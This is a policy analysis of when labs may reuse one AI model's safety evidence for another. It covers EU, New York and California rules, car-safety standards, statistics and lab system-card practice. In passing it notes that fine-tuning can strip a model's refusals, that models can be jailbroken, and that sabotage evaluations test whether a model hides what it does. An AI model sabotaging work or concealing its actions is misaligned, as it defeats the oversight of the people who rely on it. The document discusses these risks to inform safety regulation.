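A lab might read OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, apply the method to its own base model, and want to use o3 as the reference because OpenAI trained o3 with that method. o3 meets the date rule, and the lab could pay for access to it and compare benchmark scores. But the claim would fail because the lab lacks sufficient visibility into o3. It doesn't have the weights or training data, and it knows little about the filters OpenAI runs around the model. Without the visibility rule, the lab could truthfully report no known differences because it knew so little about o3.

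If a lab fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta released in July 2024, the date rule is again satisfied. This time the lab has the weights and can measure the model's abilities, tendencies and refusals itself. It's arguable whether that gives the lab sufficient visibility, since Meta hasn't released the training data. The lab will find it harder to show that the new model is no riskier. Fine-tuning that makes the model better at biology or hacking would fail the benchmark condition, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the lab has to test those again.

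The developer also has to decide which version of Llama to compare its model with, because the Code compares single versions. Meta's base model has few refusals that fine-tuning could remove, but its scores are easier to exceed. Meta's chat model has higher scores but more safeguards to lose. In either case, anyone can already download the original and remove its refusals, which limits how much risk a fine-tuned copy with weaker refusals can add.

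In the last case, a lab reruns its own recipe on a stronger base model. The lab knows its old model thoroughly, so that model is a sound reference as long as it went through a full assessment or predates the chapter. But a stronger base is meant to raise scores, and if scores relevant to a risk go up, the comparison fails for that risk. It could still hold for another risk where the scores haven't changed.

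| Condition | Recipe copied from a paper on o3 | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B | Own recipe on a stronger base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference old enough or fully assessed | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Sufficient visibility | Fails | Arguable | Holds |
| No other reason to doubt the reference | Hard for the lab to judge | Holds unless problems are known | Holds unless problems are known |
| No new route to harm | Unclear | Probably holds | Depends on the new abilities |
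| Scores no higher | Measurable | Fails if tuning adds a risky skill | Fails for most risks |
| No known difference that raises risk | Unclear | Needs new tests of refusals | Probably fails |

A common recipe is not enough in any of the three to decide whether one model's safety evidence may count for another. The test best suits a smaller or cheaper version of a lab's own model, where the lab has full visibility and the new version scores lower than the original.

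### Modified and distilled models

A company that fine-tunes Llama may never have to take the test. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued alongside the Code, the company becomes the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls fine-tuning on that scale exceptional.

The arithmetic bears that out. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which puts the limit near $1.3 \times 10^{25}$. By the usual estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a fine-tune on two billion tokens uses

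$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{9}) \approx 4.9 \times 10^{21}$$

That is about 1/2,600 of the limit. The company would have to train on more than five trillion tokens to reach it. But training on a few thousand examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals, so compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes safety.

The guidelines treat the original developer differently. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that whatever a provider later builds on one large pretraining run counts as the same model. A lab can therefore replace its entire post-training recipe without legally creating a new model. If the model's abilities or tendencies change materially, the lab must update its report and reassess the risks, but it can keep any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

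Chang and colleagues' experiments give this rule mixed support. Models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same weak points, which favours drawing the line at the run, but changing the safety data made more difference than changing the run. When a lab changes its safety data, the result is legally the same model, even though its vulnerability to jailbreaks is quite different.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also regulate by compute. Both cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and Davis Polk notes that both count later fine-tuning towards that total. New York's definition follows California's almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

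Companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under the New York law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with a little extra training is a less obvious case, because the model's total compute is already above the law's threshold. On a natural reading, the law doesn't cover that company either, since the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power.

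According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version of the act the governor signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. This applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute overall. The March 2026 amendment removed that clause. A student model trained for $6 million on a frontier model's answers is now covered only if its own training exceeds $10^{26}$ operations, however much of the teacher's ability it has acquired. The old clause addressed a real risk, since students can acquire a teacher's abilities without its safeguards, but its spending requirement would have excluded many of the companies most likely to copy frontier models.

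| | EU | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune of another company's model | No new provider below a third of the original compute | Probably outside the law |
| Student trained on a frontier model's answers | Not a modification of the teacher, so judged on its own training | Covered only above $10^{26}$ operations |
| Developer's own later post-training | Same model, with a new assessment if the change is material | New public report if "substantially modified" |

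New York has no equivalent of the EU's similarity test. A large developer must summarize its catastrophic risk assessment for each new or substantially modified frontier model, following its own published framework. A system card (the safety document a lab publishes with a model) can serve as the report. The framework must also explain when a modification is substantial, so the developer largely decides how much earlier evidence it can reuse, though it may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk.

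### How labs carry evidence over

Labs reused evidence before any of these rules applied. In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4, with an addendum to Opus 4's system card. Its policy at the time required a full assessment only when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, meaning a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning. Opus 4.1 met neither criterion. Anthropic reran some automated tests anyway and kept the safeguards it had applied to Opus 4.

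OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Its addendum describes the safeguards as largely the same as GPT-5's and refers readers to the GPT-5 system card for details, but gives new results on the standard tests for prohibited content. This is sensible because a new model's refusal rate has to be measured again, while the description of a filter still applies. However, the old description can't show whether the filter catches the new model's harmful answers as often as it caught the old one's.

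Anthropic's February 2026 risk report applied evidence about a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to all less capable models. This is fairly persuasive for sabotage, because a weaker model is usually worse at hiding what it does. It would be less persuasive for jailbreaks, because a smaller model can easily be worse at refusing harmful requests. The more capable Mythos Preview needed a separate risk update, which Anthropic published in April.

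That update shows another way reused evidence can go wrong. It disclosed an accidental exposure of the chain of thought that affected three models, so any argument that one of them was safe because Anthropic had trained it like the others would have carried over the same error. OpenAI's case is a milder example, because its rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant only provides evidence about GPT-5.4 Thinking from a related model.

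Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case sets an allowance for later improvements in advance. This allowance is more explicit and harder to stretch than a judgment made in the week of a release.

### Car parts without a car

Car makers have reused safety evidence for much longer. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part before it knows which car the part will go into. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car and shows that the part is safe if those assumptions hold. The car maker must then check each assumption against the car's actual design.

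Suppose a supplier sells a chip that controls brakes, and assumes that a separate circuit will cut the power within 10 milliseconds if the chip freezes. In one manufacturer's car, the circuit takes 50 milliseconds. The supplier's tests are still valid, but they don't support the claim that this car is safe. The manufacturer has to change the circuit or show that 50 milliseconds is fast enough.

A post-training recipe could come with a list of assumptions like the one for a chip, such as that the base model already refuses most harmful requests, that nobody grades the chain of thought, and that a classifier screens every conversation. Nobody checked the classifier assumption on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which ran without the bioweapon classifiers. I know of no published recipe with such a list. Writing one would be harder than for a chip, because a lab often doesn't know which features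 of its base model made a method work.

The same standard allows a part to count as proven in use if it has a long enough record without incidents. If incidents happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The standard requires 70% confidence that the rate is below a target, so that chance has to be at most 0.3:

$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.3}{\lambda} \approx \frac{1.2}{\lambda}$$

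For the most safety-critical parts, the target is one incident per billion hours, and showing that a part meets it requires 1.2 billion hours of service without an incident. A million cars driven for an hour a day would take a little over three years to accumulate those hours. This service record counts only for the same part in comparable use, and the manufacturer has to assess the effect of any change.

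This argument is harder to apply to a chatbot, even though a popular one accumulates conversations much faster than cars accumulate hours. The lab replaces or updates the model within months, and people attack it on purpose. Looking for a brake chip's failures doesn't make them more likely, but an attacker who finds a new jailbreak can raise a chatbot's failure rate, so a clean record before then is little evidence of the rate afterwards.

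The first Ariane 5, launched in June 1996, failed because it reused guidance software from Ariane 4 and nobody checked whether the software's assumptions still held. Engineers had reasoned that one number, related to horizontal speed, could never get too large for the space reserved for it, which was true for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different path and picked up horizontal speed faster, so the number overflowed. Because the main guidance unit and its backup ran the same software, both shut down. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

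### Which parts of a safety claim carry over

Part of a safety claim is about the world rather than the model. The Code calls this "model-independent information" and lists literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews among the ways to gather it. It also cites advantages to labs sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. The table applies the same idea to the other parts of a claim.

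| Part of the claim | Can another model's claim reuse it? | What the lab still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Mostly | Whether new abilities open new routes to harm |
| Test design | Mostly | Whether the test is hard enough and set up correctly |
| Reason a method should work | Partly | Whether the new model meets the method's assumptions |
| List of past failures | Yes, as a warning | Whether the new model has them too |
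| Measured behaviour | No | Everything, on the new model |
| Safeguards | The design only | Whether they run here and catch this model's failures |

A threat model describes how harm could happen, such as the steps a novice might take to make a biological weapon and where a chatbot could help. The steps are the same whichever lab built the chatbot. But a stronger model may help with a step that used to stop people, so the lab has to go through the steps again.

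A test design can be reused on another model, but it will have the same blind spots, and even a well-designed test can be set up badly. Each of Irregular's clients could have checked for itself, before a run, whether the test environment was really closed.

The explanation of why a method should work is the part most likely to mislead, because it seems to apply to any model. In Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training usually made already sycophantic models worse, even though it sounds as if it should make any model more reliable. A lab that borrows a method therefore needs to measure the method's effect on its own model before relying on the same explanation.

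Measurements of one model's behaviour don't carry over to another, because even models from reruns of the same recipe can behave noticeably differently. A lab can still use old measurements to decide which failures to look for first and to estimate how many trials it will need.

### What reuse saves and what it risks

Reusing an earlier model's safety evidence saves time. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and gives a public call of 20 business days as an example of how to search for outside evaluators. A lab that did one after the other would spend eight weeks on them. If the new model is a slightly cheaper version of the old one, or fixes a safety problem in it, users spend those weeks with the worse model. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and evaluating a near copy leaves them less time for something new.

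Reusing an older model's safety evidence saves more testing when the failure is rarer. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below $p$, a lab needs about $3/p$ trials without a failure. For a limit of 2%, that is 150 trials, so few that a lab has little reason to rely on an older model's result. For a limit of one in a million, it is three million trials, and evidence from a similar model starts to look attractive. But nobody has good measurements of how much such rare failures vary between similar models.

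Suppose, as a made-up example, that a new model's failure rate is the reference model's multiplied by a random factor, and that the factor is between a half and two for about two thirds of new models (its logarithm follows a bell curve centred on no change). If the reference model fails at half the permitted rate, about 16% of new models will exceed the limit. To reduce that to about 2%, the reference model has to fail at a quarter of the permitted rate. The Code's "sufficiently wide safety margin" calls for this kind of calculation, which a lab can do only if it has measured several models built by the recipe.

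Small increases could also add up. If each of ten successive models scored 3% higher than the one before, the last would score about 30% higher than the first. The Code probably prevents this, because a reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped outside evaluation arguably hasn't. The text is unclear on this point, and clarification from the AI Office would be worthwhile.

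The main objection to reuse is that the lab makes nearly every judgment itself. It picks the benchmarks, decides which differences matter and writes the justification. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more generally that providers still partly define what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. For similarity claims, this would at least let outsiders see which differences a lab had considered and dismissed.

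GovAI finds biological risk evaluations hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. A lab that used a rival's published score as its reference could pass only because the rival had tested its model more thoroughly and so got a higher score. Running both models through the same test avoids this problem, but requires access that rivals seldom give each other.

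The test's waiver of outside evaluation is also awkward, because that is the part of the process that depends least on the lab's own judgment. In Britain, which has no such rules, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation. A narrower exemption could still require a short outside check of the similarity claim, to confirm the benchmark scores and look for differences the lab missed. That would take evaluators much less time than a full assessment.

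For now, the AI Office is responsible for that check. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If either company found reason in the answers to doubt a model it was using as a reference, the six months would start for every model that depended on that reference model.
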